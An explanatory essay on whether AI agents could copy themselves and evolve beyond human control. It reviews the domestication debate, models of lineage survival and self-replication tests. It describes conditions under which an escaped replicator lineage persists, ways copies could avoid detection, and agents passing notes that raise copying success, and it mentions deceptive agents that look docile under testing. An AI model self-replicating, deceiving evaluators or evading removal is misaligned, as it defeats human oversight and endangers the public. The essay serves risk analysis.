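In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies already exposes AI systems to natural selection, which would make them selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. This disagreement led to a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about whether people control AI reproduction and whether they can keep control of it.

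Boudry and Friederich took their criterion from biology, where a population counts as domesticated if people decide which of its members breed. By that standard many house cats are only half domesticated, because they roam and choose their own mates. Dogs are domesticated, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI systems were domesticated too, because people decided which ones to develop, release and retire. They acknowledged that domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality. They also accepted that systems that copied themselves without supervision would "go feral", could then evolve as wild organisms do, and could pose a grave danger.

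The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026), the paper that started the PNAS exchange. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction in "breeder" settings, while in "ecosystem" settings selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers warned that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

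They were less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeding would stay safe. Farmers bred cattle and crops for traits such as milk and yield, which did not affect the farmers' ability to control them. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the very gap that lets people stay in charge. They also doubted that anybody controls the whole process. In passages that Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes, they pointed out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and attackers for offensive capability. Their main recommendation, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports it, was central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and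 complete". (How complete control has to be is a separate question.)

Boudry published his response as an essay, which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and as a shorter letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He answered that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme, and their varied preferences made the breeds develop in many different ways. An AI that a criminal selects for fraud is dangerous, but the criminal's aims explain its traits.

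Boudry also denied that greater ability brings a wish to escape. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. He disputed one of the paper's main examples of a drift towards open-ended evolution, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents write modified versions of themselves. He classed it as breeding because its designers score the agents on standard programming tests and let the scores largely decide which ones become parents. He still supported a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild and thought some would probably get loose one day, by accident or through malice.

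Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintained in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong. They argued that developers must judge complex systems by their behaviour, but behavioural tests are poor at finding rare, catastrophic failures. Deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves to other machines. They granted that evolution had not produced this ability, but argued that the ability makes an ecosystem possible. Since experts disagree and the worst outcomes include the collapse of society, they wanted regulation to assume the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

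In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that developers can judge AI systems only by their behaviour, which carries some risk. But he noted that breeders chose dogs the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He objected that the precautionary principle ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power. He also argued that current models only appear to deceive, because whether they succeed does not affect their future reproduction.

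Both sides regard unsupervised self-copying as dangerous and want to forbid it, but they disagree about how close it is and how well breeders can see what they are breeding. On the second point, the comparison with dog breeding is weaker than Boudry suggests. A dog that hides its aggression from a breeder will probably show it to somebody eventually, and it can have only so many puppies before then. But a developer can start a million copies of a model before anyone discovers the situation in which it stops refusing.

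Boudry has the better case about agents that people choose to run. In the model, a large a favours whatever developers select, and developers have good reasons to select refusal. But we can't conclude anything from this about b − m for an agent that has escaped. Stray dogs still breed freely after centuries of careful dog breeding. Domestication may still affect organisms that escape. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants turn wild, observes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive without people. An escaped agent might likewise be poor at finding machines and money, which would lower its copying rate, but nobody can infer that rate from the agent's history.

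In another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed five checks for telling which setting a system is in: whether an agent can start new instances by itself, whether its instructions, memory or tools persist in them, whether these can change, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the agent can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. They also wanted developers to keep lineage records of instructions, memories and modified models. These would show whether refusal had survived each modification, but only for copies made by people who keep the records.

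### When people allocate the computing power

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines the breeder setting in a case where AI systems design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs, and humans decide how much computing power to give its descendants. That allocation is the program's fitness, so people control which programs multiply but not what the programs design.

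Harris measures long-run success by a "lineage exponent", the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation, averaged geometrically over many generations. If one family of programs has a steady exponent higher than all the others, its share of the population approaches 100 percent. For example, two families that start at the same size, with exponents of 1.3 and 1.2, would differ in size by a factor of about 55 after fifty generations. Comparing exponents corresponds to comparing a − d with b − m. If people consistently gave more computing power to programs that refused to copy themselves, and those programs designed successors that also refused, programs that refuse would come to dominate the population.

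The second condition may not hold. Harris calls a trait heritable only if every possible descendant of a program with the trait also has it. An exact duplicate of a refusing model meets this standard, but a newly designed successor might not. He also found that fitness need not rise across generations, because programs can keep designing worse successors. But fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Faithful copying therefore helps preserve refusal as well as spread it.

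In the model, evolution favours deception alongside real ability if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness. By the same reasoning, people who reward agents for seeming unwilling to copy themselves may get agents that are good at seeming unwilling. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. A test can record whether an agent copied itself during the test, but it is harder to score what the agent would do unobserved.

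The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that every program gets its computing power from people. It does not cover a replicator that steals server time, because no human would have assigned that replicator's fitness.

### A supply of refusers

When developers do the copying, agents that refuse to copy themselves can still be replaced. Even if every running agent disappeared, developers could rebuild the population from a stored copy of the weights, which the Shakers could not do. Refusal can therefore persist even though refusers have no offspring, as long as developers keep the file, have machines to run it on, and go on choosing models that refuse. Besides refusing, these agents could act in ways that affect replicators. Boudry, for instance, expects docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

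None of this changes the growth of a lineage that runs on its own copy of the weights and finds its own machines. It grows at b − m however many refusing agents developers start, because a does not appear in the equation for R.

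## Whether one replicator founds a lasting lineage

The growth rate b − m describes the average of many lineages. A lineage that starts from a single replicator can do much worse, because one deletion on the first day can end it. If it survives its first few generations, its later growth depends on whether its copies interfere with one another. It can adapt to people's efforts to stop it only if some copies differ from their parents and pass those differences on.

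### The odds for a single founder

Suppose that each replicator makes copies at the rate b and disappears at the rate m, regardless of what happens to the others. Mathematicians call this a birth–death process. Let q be the probability that a lineage with one founder eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the founder is either removal, with probability m/(b + m), or copying, with probability b/(b + m). Removal ends the lineage. After copying there are two replicators, and the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². Therefore:

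q = m/(b + m) + q² × b/(b + m)

This rearranges to (q − 1) × (b × q − m) = 0, so q is either 1 or m/b. The smaller solution is correct because the probability of dying out within a given number of generations starts at zero and rises with that number, levelling off at the first solution it reaches. The lineage therefore dies out with probability m/b if b is greater than m, and is certain to die out otherwise.

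If b is 0.3 and m is 0.2 per day, a lone founder's lineage has a 2/3 chance of dying out, even though the reproduction number is 1.5. With five independent founders, the chance that all five lineages die out is (2/3)^5, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one lasts is about 87 percent.

| Reproduction number (b/m) | One founder's lineage lasts | At least one of five lasts | Founders needed for a 95% chance |
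|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 38% | 32 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 87% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 5 | 80% | more than 99.9% | 2 |

Most lineages that die out do so early. With b at 0.3 and m at 0.2, 56 percent of lineages have died out by day 10 and 66 percent by day 30, and only about 1 percent more die out after that. A lineage that reaches ten members has less than a 2 percent chance of dying out, because the descendants of all ten would have to die out. It is reasonable to call a lineage of that size established.

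Surviving lineages are also larger than the growth rate suggests. On day 30, the average lineage has 20 members, counting those that have died out, but the surviving lineages average about 58. Investigators who estimate the growth rate from the size of an established lineage would therefore tend to overestimate it.

The formula assumes that replicators fail independently, but copies that run through one company's account can fail together. If there is a 1 percent chance each day of an event that removes every copy, a lineage has about a 3 percent chance of getting through a year without one, however large it has grown.

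Similar founders may also share a weakness. Suppose they all have the same reproduction number, which is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.75. One founder then has a one-in-six chance of starting a lasting lineage and five have a 43 percent chance, but even a thousand founders cannot raise the chance above 50 percent, because every lineage eventually dies out if the number is 0.75.

The odds also depend on how evenly the replicators reproduce. In the birth–death process with b/m at 1.5, 40 percent of replicators disappear without making a copy. Suppose instead that only one replicator in ten finds a well-funded account and makes fifteen copies there, while the other nine make none. The reproduction number is still 1.5, but a lone founder's lineage dies out 94 percent of the time.

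### When copies hinder or help one another

In the birth–death process, a replicator copies itself at the same rate however many others there are, which makes the average growth exponential. A more general equation allows for copies that affect one another. If x is the number of replicators and k is a constant, then, leaving removal aside:

change in x per day = k × x^p

| Growth law | Copying rate of each replicator as numbers rise | Two types competing for the same resources |
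|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | stays the same | the faster type takes over |
| Sub-exponential (p below 1) | falls | both can persist |
| Cooperative (p above 1) | rises | the type that starts out more common tends to win |

Sub-exponential growth is familiar from chemistry. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) describes short strands of genetic material that serve as templates for their own copies. A new strand stays attached to the one it formed on, and neither can be copied again until they separate. Separated strands of the same type can also pair up again, so the more strands there are, the larger the share stuck in pairs. In almost all experiments, p is close to 1/2.

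When p is 1/2, a faster type no longer drives out a slower one. If one type copies itself twice as fast as another, it becomes four times as common, and the ratio then stays at four. Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, pointed out this consequence in *Simple growth laws and selection consequences* (1991). The result would be "survival of everybody" instead of survival of the fittest. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* (Duim and Otto, 2017) gives a general condition that Szathmáry and Shneior Lifson worked out for replicators that share building blocks. The weaker type dies out only if the rate of copying rises with the number of replicators at least as steeply as the rate of destruction does. Destruction is usually proportional to the number of replicators, so copying must be at least proportional to it too, which means exponential growth or faster.

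Szathmáry has since helped to correct the idea that everybody survives. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, traces the idea to a shortcut in the equation. With p at 1/2, each replicator's growth rate is k/√x, which rises without limit as x approaches zero, so no type can die out. The paper instead models how strands pair up and separate. When a type is rare, its strands seldom meet, so it grows exponentially at a fixed maximum rate. It can enter an established mixture only if that rate is higher than the rate at which strands of every type wash away. Many types can coexist in this model, but the slowest die out.

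Kovács and colleagues also added a type whose free strands never pair up, so it grows exponentially however many strands there are. In one example with ten types, the exponential type has a growth rate of 2.0. By their invasion condition, the five types with higher rates can persist beside it, but the four with lower rates cannot. If the system then has room for more strands, the exponential type takes all the extra room. The other types' share of the mixture shrinks, and chance fluctuations can eventually eliminate them.

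Copies of a rare type hardly hinder one another, so crowding does little to stop a lone replicator from starting a lineage, though it can limit how large the lineage becomes.

Software lineages could coexist if each one hindered itself more than it hindered the others. This could happen if investigators learned to recognise and delete the most common lineage's files. Rarer lineages with different files would escape, and each lineage would become easier to find as it grew. But if all lineages compete for the same cheap servers, crowding slows them all equally and the fastest lineage takes over. Kovács and colleagues make the same point about ecology, where slower growth at high numbers preserves diversity only if each species limits itself more than it limits others.

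Cooperative growth, by contrast, makes a lone newcomer likely to die out. Suppose that replicators pool their money for servers, so that each one copies itself at a rate of 0.02 per day times the number of replicators, and that each is removed at a rate of 0.2 per day. A lone replicator's copying rate is then a tenth of its removal rate, and copying outpaces removal only when there are more than ten replicators. In a birth–death process with these rates, a single founder has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of starting a lasting lineage, while a group of twenty released together has a better than 99 percent chance.

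A hypercycle, the best-known cooperative system in the study of life's origins, is a ring of molecules in which each one speeds up the copying of the next. Szilágyi and colleagues note that an established hypercycle is hard to replace, even with a better one, because the new one starts with too few molecules. But hypercycles are vulnerable to parasites, molecules that are copied faster because of one member but don't speed up the copying of the next. If the ring speeds up a parasite's copying enough, it collapses. A replicator lineage that shared money could fail in the same way if some copies began spending from the common account without paying in.

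### Which growth law fits software

An agent that carries its own weights should multiply exponentially at first if four assumptions hold: each copy can find and pay for a machine without help from other copies, suitable machines are plentiful, copies do not obstruct one another, and each copy's risk of removal does not depend on how many copies exist. The first assumption matters most for a lone founder. If copies need one another's help to get machines, growth is cooperative and the founder will probably fail.

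Software avoids the pairing problem that slows down chemical replicators, because a file remains usable while a computer copies it. A 140-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. The copying rate of a large model therefore probably depends more on how long each copy takes to obtain a suitable machine and the money to run it than on transfer time.

Ordinary malicious software shows that exponential growth is possible. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reconstructs the spread of a program that copied itself between database servers. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Growth became sub-exponential after about three minutes because parts of the network could not carry all the traffic the copies sent.

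The Slammer worm is a poor guide to the growth rate of an AI lineage. It fit in a single network packet and used machines that other people were already paying for. An agent with billions of weights needs specialised processors, which are scarcer, and somebody is more likely to notice when they are busy.

The shape of the network also affects how fast a lineage grows. If copies could reach only neighbouring machines on a large grid, the lineage would spread outwards, and only the copies at its edge would find free machines. The occupied area would then grow with the square of time, which is the p = 1/2 law. This pattern is less likely on the open internet, where any machine can contact almost any other, than inside a closed network whose machines can reach only a few others.

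### Copying too well and copying too badly

A lineage of exact duplicates grows without evolving. Copying errors supply variation, but if there are too many, the lineage loses the traits that made it work.

The chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how many errors a lineage can tolerate. Let A be the rate at which a working sequence copies itself, B the rate at which faulty versions copy themselves, and Q the probability that a copy is exact. The working sequence makes exact copies at the rate Q × A, so it persists in competition with the faulty versions only if Q × A is greater than B. If the sequence has L units and each has a probability u of being copied wrongly, Q is (1 − u)^L, or approximately e^(−uL). Eigen's condition then becomes:

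L < ln(A/B) / u

Szilágyi and colleagues work through a case with an error rate of 1 percent per unit, which is realistic for copying without efficient enzymes. If the working sequence copies itself about 2.7 times as fast as the faulty versions, it can be at most about 100 units long, a limit known as the error threshold. Copying ten times as fast as the faulty versions would raise the limit only to about 230 units, whereas cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 1,000. According to Duim and Otto, viruses adapt quickly because they copy themselves with nearly as many errors as the threshold allows.

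A 140-gigabyte file contains about 1.1 trillion bits. To copy it exactly more than half the time, a computer would have to average fewer than one error per 1.6 trillion bits. Software manages this by calculating a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, before and after the transfer, and sending the data again if the two differ. The error threshold therefore does not stop an agent that copies its weights as a file. It could matter for an agent that wrote out its own instructions from memory or trained each new copy from scratch.

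Imperfect inheritance lowers the chance that a founder's lineage lasts, and it can make the lineage subcritical. With b at 0.3 and m at 0.2, a lone founder's lineage has a one-in-three chance of lasting if every copy inherits the tendency to copy, but only a one-in-six chance if 80 percent do.

### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether language models can reproduce in ways that allow them to evolve. In the main experiments, each model carries a "genome", a short program written as text. A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs this program. The program builds a new language model and trains it to write out the same text when prompted. The box then prompts the new model and uses whatever it writes as the next genome. A language model picks each character at random, according to the probabilities it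 has learned, so it occasionally writes a wrong one. These errors are the mutations. The box supplies computing power and treats all models alike, but never edits a genome.

The first founder was tiny by current standards, with a genome of 1,791 characters and about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The others had errors in their program code, and every error was fatal. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. Errors in the comments were not fatal, and offspring inherited them. A misspelling that arose in one model's comments appeared in all 20 of that model's offspring and in all 20 offspring of one of those.

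To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Its training settings, such as the width of the model, depended on 48 short lines that errors could change without breaking the program. Every model had the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. From these offspring, 100 were drawn at random to form the next generation.

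In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By generation 16, 88 could, and they copied themselves exactly 92 percent of the time. Two mutations explained the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the short lines. One mutation made the model wider, and the other raised its learning rate. Nobody scored the models on accuracy, but accurate copiers left more offspring that could reproduce. The experiment followed a single population, so it shows that such improvement can happen but not how often it does.

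In an earlier run, Hintze had favoured parents that reproduced quickly, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population was extinct a generation later. An AI lineage could die out the same way if its members rushed to set up copies that could not copy themselves.

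Hintze also followed single lines of descent for longer. One genome carried a table of moves for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Its training program deliberately varied only the table. Hintze repeatedly chose the offspring that played best, and the table was perfect after 107 steps, or about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. Another genome carried 100 facts that did not affect which offspring he chose. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines contained errors and the model could answer only 84 of the questions.

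If a replicator reproduced by training its copies, restraints that developers trained into it could decay in the same way, unless they helped it reproduce. A replicator that copied its weights exactly would pass those restraints on unchanged.

### Why exact copiers tend to stay exact

Another of Hintze's experiments more closely resembled an escaped agent that copies its own weights. Models with about 10,000 weights wrote a program that copied those weights and changed a few at random. The program also contained a table for the falling-block game, and models that played better had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores among the models that could still reproduce rose from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent and then stalled.

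At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations stopped mutating instead. In each, a chance error had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, so models with the error made copies identical to themselves. These models left more working offspring because none of their copies carried a new fatal change, and the error spread through the population. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which identical copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

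Hintze concludes that evolution in a lineage of this kind tends to limit itself. Most changes are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying, and software, unlike living things, can copy itself perfectly.

Reproduction by training would allow more variation, but it takes a lot of computing time for a model with useful abilities. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial language model with 0.6 billion weights, to train a blank model of the same design. After about two days on a rented processor, or three on a high-end gaming card, the new model could write out its genome almost perfectly. On seven standard tests, however, it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimated that training a population of 100 better-taught offspring on one gaming card would take about four and a half years.

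Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write the genome and had to learn it from Hintze. He asked nine leading models to write a genome for a small replicator, and five produced genomes that worked for at least two generations, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights. So the models that can write a replicator are still much larger than those that can cheaply train their own successors.

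An agent that copies its weights exactly could still evolve, because its instructions and notes can change. A copy that discovers a cheaper hosting company could pass a note about it to its own copies, and selection could act on the difference. Agents that edited only their notes would also avoid the problem that ruined Hintze's populations, where most changes damaged the copying program. Hintze also suggests that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy further on text that the model has inherited and varied, but nobody appears to have tested this.

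### Self-copying programs in Avida

Researchers have studied the evolution of much simpler self-copying programs for decades. In Avida, a software world built for this purpose, short programs compete for memory and processor time, and the system introduces random errors when they copy themselves. Most experiments start from a human-written program, which leaves open whether self-copiers in general can evolve or only well-designed ones.

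In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze generated three billion random programs, a billion at each of three lengths, to look for self-copiers that nobody had designed. They found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could too. They evolved ten populations of 3,600 from each one for a thousand generations. Most of the 170 founders had descendants that copied themselves more than twice as successfully as the founder had. About 3 percent did not, and the researchers called these evolutionarily sterile.

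The study also tested whether 58 of these programs could acquire the ability to perform simple logical operations, which earned them extra processor time. All 58 did so in at least one of ten attempts. The human-written program succeeded in only one of ten, fewer than any of the random programs.

In a follow-up study, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) found that improvements in copying can hinder other improvements. They examined 75 random programs that could reproduce at a fixed length. When they switched off random errors, 22 programs copied themselves exactly. The other 53 always miscopied themselves, but their descendants eventually included exact copiers.

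Of the 75 programs, 62 used one copying method and 12 used another. The 62 became faster copiers, and 26 of them acquired a new ability in at least one population. Only 7 of the 62 acquired a new ability when the researchers first let them evolve for speed. The changes that made them faster had used up parts of the program where new abilities could have arisen. Of the 12 programs with the other method, 10 gained new abilities even after evolving for speed.

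These results suggest that most self-copiers can evolve if their copies vary, but Avida guarantees that variation because the researchers set the error rate and a program cannot reduce it to zero, as Hintze's models did. Avida's programs are also only 8 to 30 instructions long, so they have far fewer ways to break than an agent does. LaBar and colleagues mention computer viruses as self-copiers that do not seem to evolve.

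### How a failing lineage can be rescued

A subcritical lineage may produce many copies before it dies out, and one of them might differ in a way that lets the lineage grow. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue.

Write R0 for the reproduction number b/m. A founder makes R0 copies on average, these make R0² between them, and so on. The expected total size of a subcritical lineage, including its founder, is:

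1 + R0 + R0² + R0³ + … = 1/(1 − R0)

The lineage's average total size, counting the founder, is 2 if R0 is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. The last two lineages would both eventually die out, but raising R0 by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the average number of copies from 9 to 99, and each copy is another opportunity for change.

Suppose one copy in a thousand changes into a type with a reproduction number of 1.5. The new type survives its first generations one time in three. A single founder then has about a 0.3 percent chance of starting a lasting lineage if the original type's R0 is 0.9, and about a 1.3 percent chance if it is 0.99.

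Simple multiplication would give 3.3 percent for the second case, because a founder's lineage has an average of 99 copies, each is changed with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a third of the changed ones succeed. The true figure is lower because these lineages vary greatly in size. About half the founders with an R0 of 0.99 never make a copy, and a few have thousands of descendants. Those few raise the average, but each lineage counts as only one success even if several of its changed copies succeed.

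In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), Rustom Antia and colleagues used this kind of calculation to study animal diseases that infect people but at first spread too poorly to cause an epidemic. They found that the chance of a pathogen adapting to people depends strongly on its initial R0, even when that is below 1. Changes in how people live can therefore make an epidemic more likely by lengthening chains of infection, even if the original pathogen's R0 stays below 1.

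The chance of rescue also depends heavily on how many changes are needed. If rescue takes two changes instead of one, each with a chance of one in a thousand, and the first brings no benefit by itself, the chance of rescue at an R0 of 0.9 falls from about 3 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100,000.

Nobody knows how often copies of an AI agent would change in a useful way. Viruses mutate at random, but an agent that kept a record of why its earlier copies failed might work out a fix and pass it on, which could make useful changes much more common than in biology. If the copies are exact, with fixed instructions and no shared notes, a shrinking lineage cannot recover by adapting. It could still start to grow if servers became cheaper or administrators became slower to remove it.

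## What tests show about AI copying and refusal

The values of b and m in the examples so far are invented. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, and how often they do so without being told to. Most of these tests measure the share of attempts that succeed, not copies per day. If an agent makes k attempts a day and each succeeds with probability p, its copying rate b is k × p. If it makes n attempts on average over its lifetime, its reproduction number is n × p.

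### Copying on instruction

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on 86 tasks from four areas of self-copying: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. The models succeeded at many tasks and were improving quickly, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which published the benchmark, the models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it.

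RepliBench tests the steps of self-copying separately, so a model that passes every step might still fail to put them together. The benchmark is better at ruling self-copying out, because a model that fails a necessary step probably can't copy itself.

At about the same time, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told AI systems to copy themselves without explaining how, and ran ten trials with each model. Some trials succeeded even with models of 14 billion weights, and larger models succeeded more often.

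Palisade Research (2026), an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could copy themselves from one machine to another in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the agents were instructed to copy themselves and worked in a controlled network with deliberately placed weaknesses. A successful agent left a model running on the second machine with its supporting software and instructions. Because those instructions included the one to copy itself, the new copy could repeat the process on a third machine.

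Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33 percent. Even these low success rates could sustain a lineage if replicators lasted long enough to keep trying. At 33 percent, a replicator's reproduction number exceeds 1 if it makes just over three attempts in its lifetime, and at 6 percent it needs about seventeen. In a monitored network, however, a failed attempt may expose the replicator, which raises m.

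Two leading commercial models also took part, with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates had improved sharply over the past year. But both commercial models copied Qwen's weights, not their own. A copy that Opus set up would run on Qwen and presumably succeed at Qwen's lower rate, so the 81 percent would apply only to the first generation.

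### Eight machines and a doubling time of days

A replicator might get around the scarcity of specialised processors by running on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this for Anthropic, which develops Claude, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

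The main test used a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, completed the copying process on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model in the test completed it without GLM-5.2's help. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

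The test was also easier than real life because the imitation devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, because its 744 billion weights were far too many for the devices to hold. It ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

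Two other experiments used smaller models. In one, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the other, a model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 Android TV boxes but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day.

The models that can reliably complete the process are therefore too large for cheap devices, and those that fit still make mistakes when they combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This rough estimate extrapolates a general index of AI capability, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index but still be worse at copying.

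The researchers expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, possibly "with a doubling time of days". A doubling time of T days means a growth rate of ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T, per day. That is 0.35 for two days and 0.10 for a week, a range that includes the rates of 0.10 and 0.14 used in earlier examples. The doubling time is the researchers' expectation, not a measurement in the wild. Going from one machine to eight takes only three doublings.

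Their estimates of setup time point to a similar range. According to Tom's Hardware, at the speed measured on the TV boxes, the 9-billion-weight model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device, and the 26-billion-weight model would need 71 to 150 hours. If each replicator sets up one copy at a time, every attempt works, and nobody removes any copies, the number of replicators doubles every 1.2 to 2.1 days with the smaller model and every 3 to 6 days with the larger one.

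That could be too fast for the larger model, because each copy needs fifteen boxes. If every box took 71 hours, one copy would take more than six weeks. An agent could probably save the commands that worked on the first box and reuse them, so the real time might be somewhere in between.

Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. The threat is less remote than that total suggests, because a growing number of agents would share the work. If every infected device ran an agent, going from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days at 28 hours per doubling. The spread is therefore limited by how many machines each agent needs rather than by the total amount of work.

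Copying might also speed up with practice. A Russian news report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), describes an experiment in which agents left their successors notes on what had worked and what had failed. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent in later ones. With the same number of attempts per lifetime, this rise would lift a reproduction number of 0.8 to about 1.5, so a dying lineage would start to grow. The notes evidently helped, whereas most changes to copied weights or code in Hintze's experiments did harm.

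### Whether this counts as self-replication

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

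Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. But his objection is weaker against the Palisade experiment, in which Qwen models installed Qwen weights on other machines along with the instruction to copy. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full combination of a small model copying its own weights across cheap devices that have ordinary security and have not been set up to help it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but told Geo News that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

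### How quickly copies would disappear

None of these experiments measured a removal rate for AI replicators in the field, but Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, gave a reason to expect a high one. He told The Guardian, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that a replicator would make a lot of noise if it sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it reached a new machine. He also compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

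His objection is strongest for large models in company networks. At half a byte per weight, a model with 9 billion weights is only 4.5 gigabytes, about the size of a film, and few households monitor their traffic. A new copy could also download its weights from a public website instead of receiving them from its parent. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents that call a hosted model would create hardly any traffic, because they need to copy only a few text files.

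Running on small devices creates other risks for a replicator. Tom's Hardware notes that a model split across several machines needs them to communicate constantly, which would make it very easy to detect. Splitting also makes a copy more fragile. If a copy needs all fifteen of its machines and has no spares, losing any one of them stops it, so a loss rate of 0.02 per day for each machine becomes a removal rate of about 0.3 per day for the copy.

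The closest we have to a measured removal rate is for Mirai, an ordinary malicious program that infected household devices. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, isolating infected networks cleaned up 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days. If infections fell at a constant proportional rate, it was −ln(0.08)/14, or about 0.18 per day.

Suppose that AI replicators disappeared at the same rate, and that the expected doubling time of days leaves removal out of account. The doubling time then determines b, and the growth rate is b − 0.18:

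| Doubling time without removal | Copying rate (b) per day | Growth rate with m = 0.18 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.35 | 0.17 | doubles about every 4 days |
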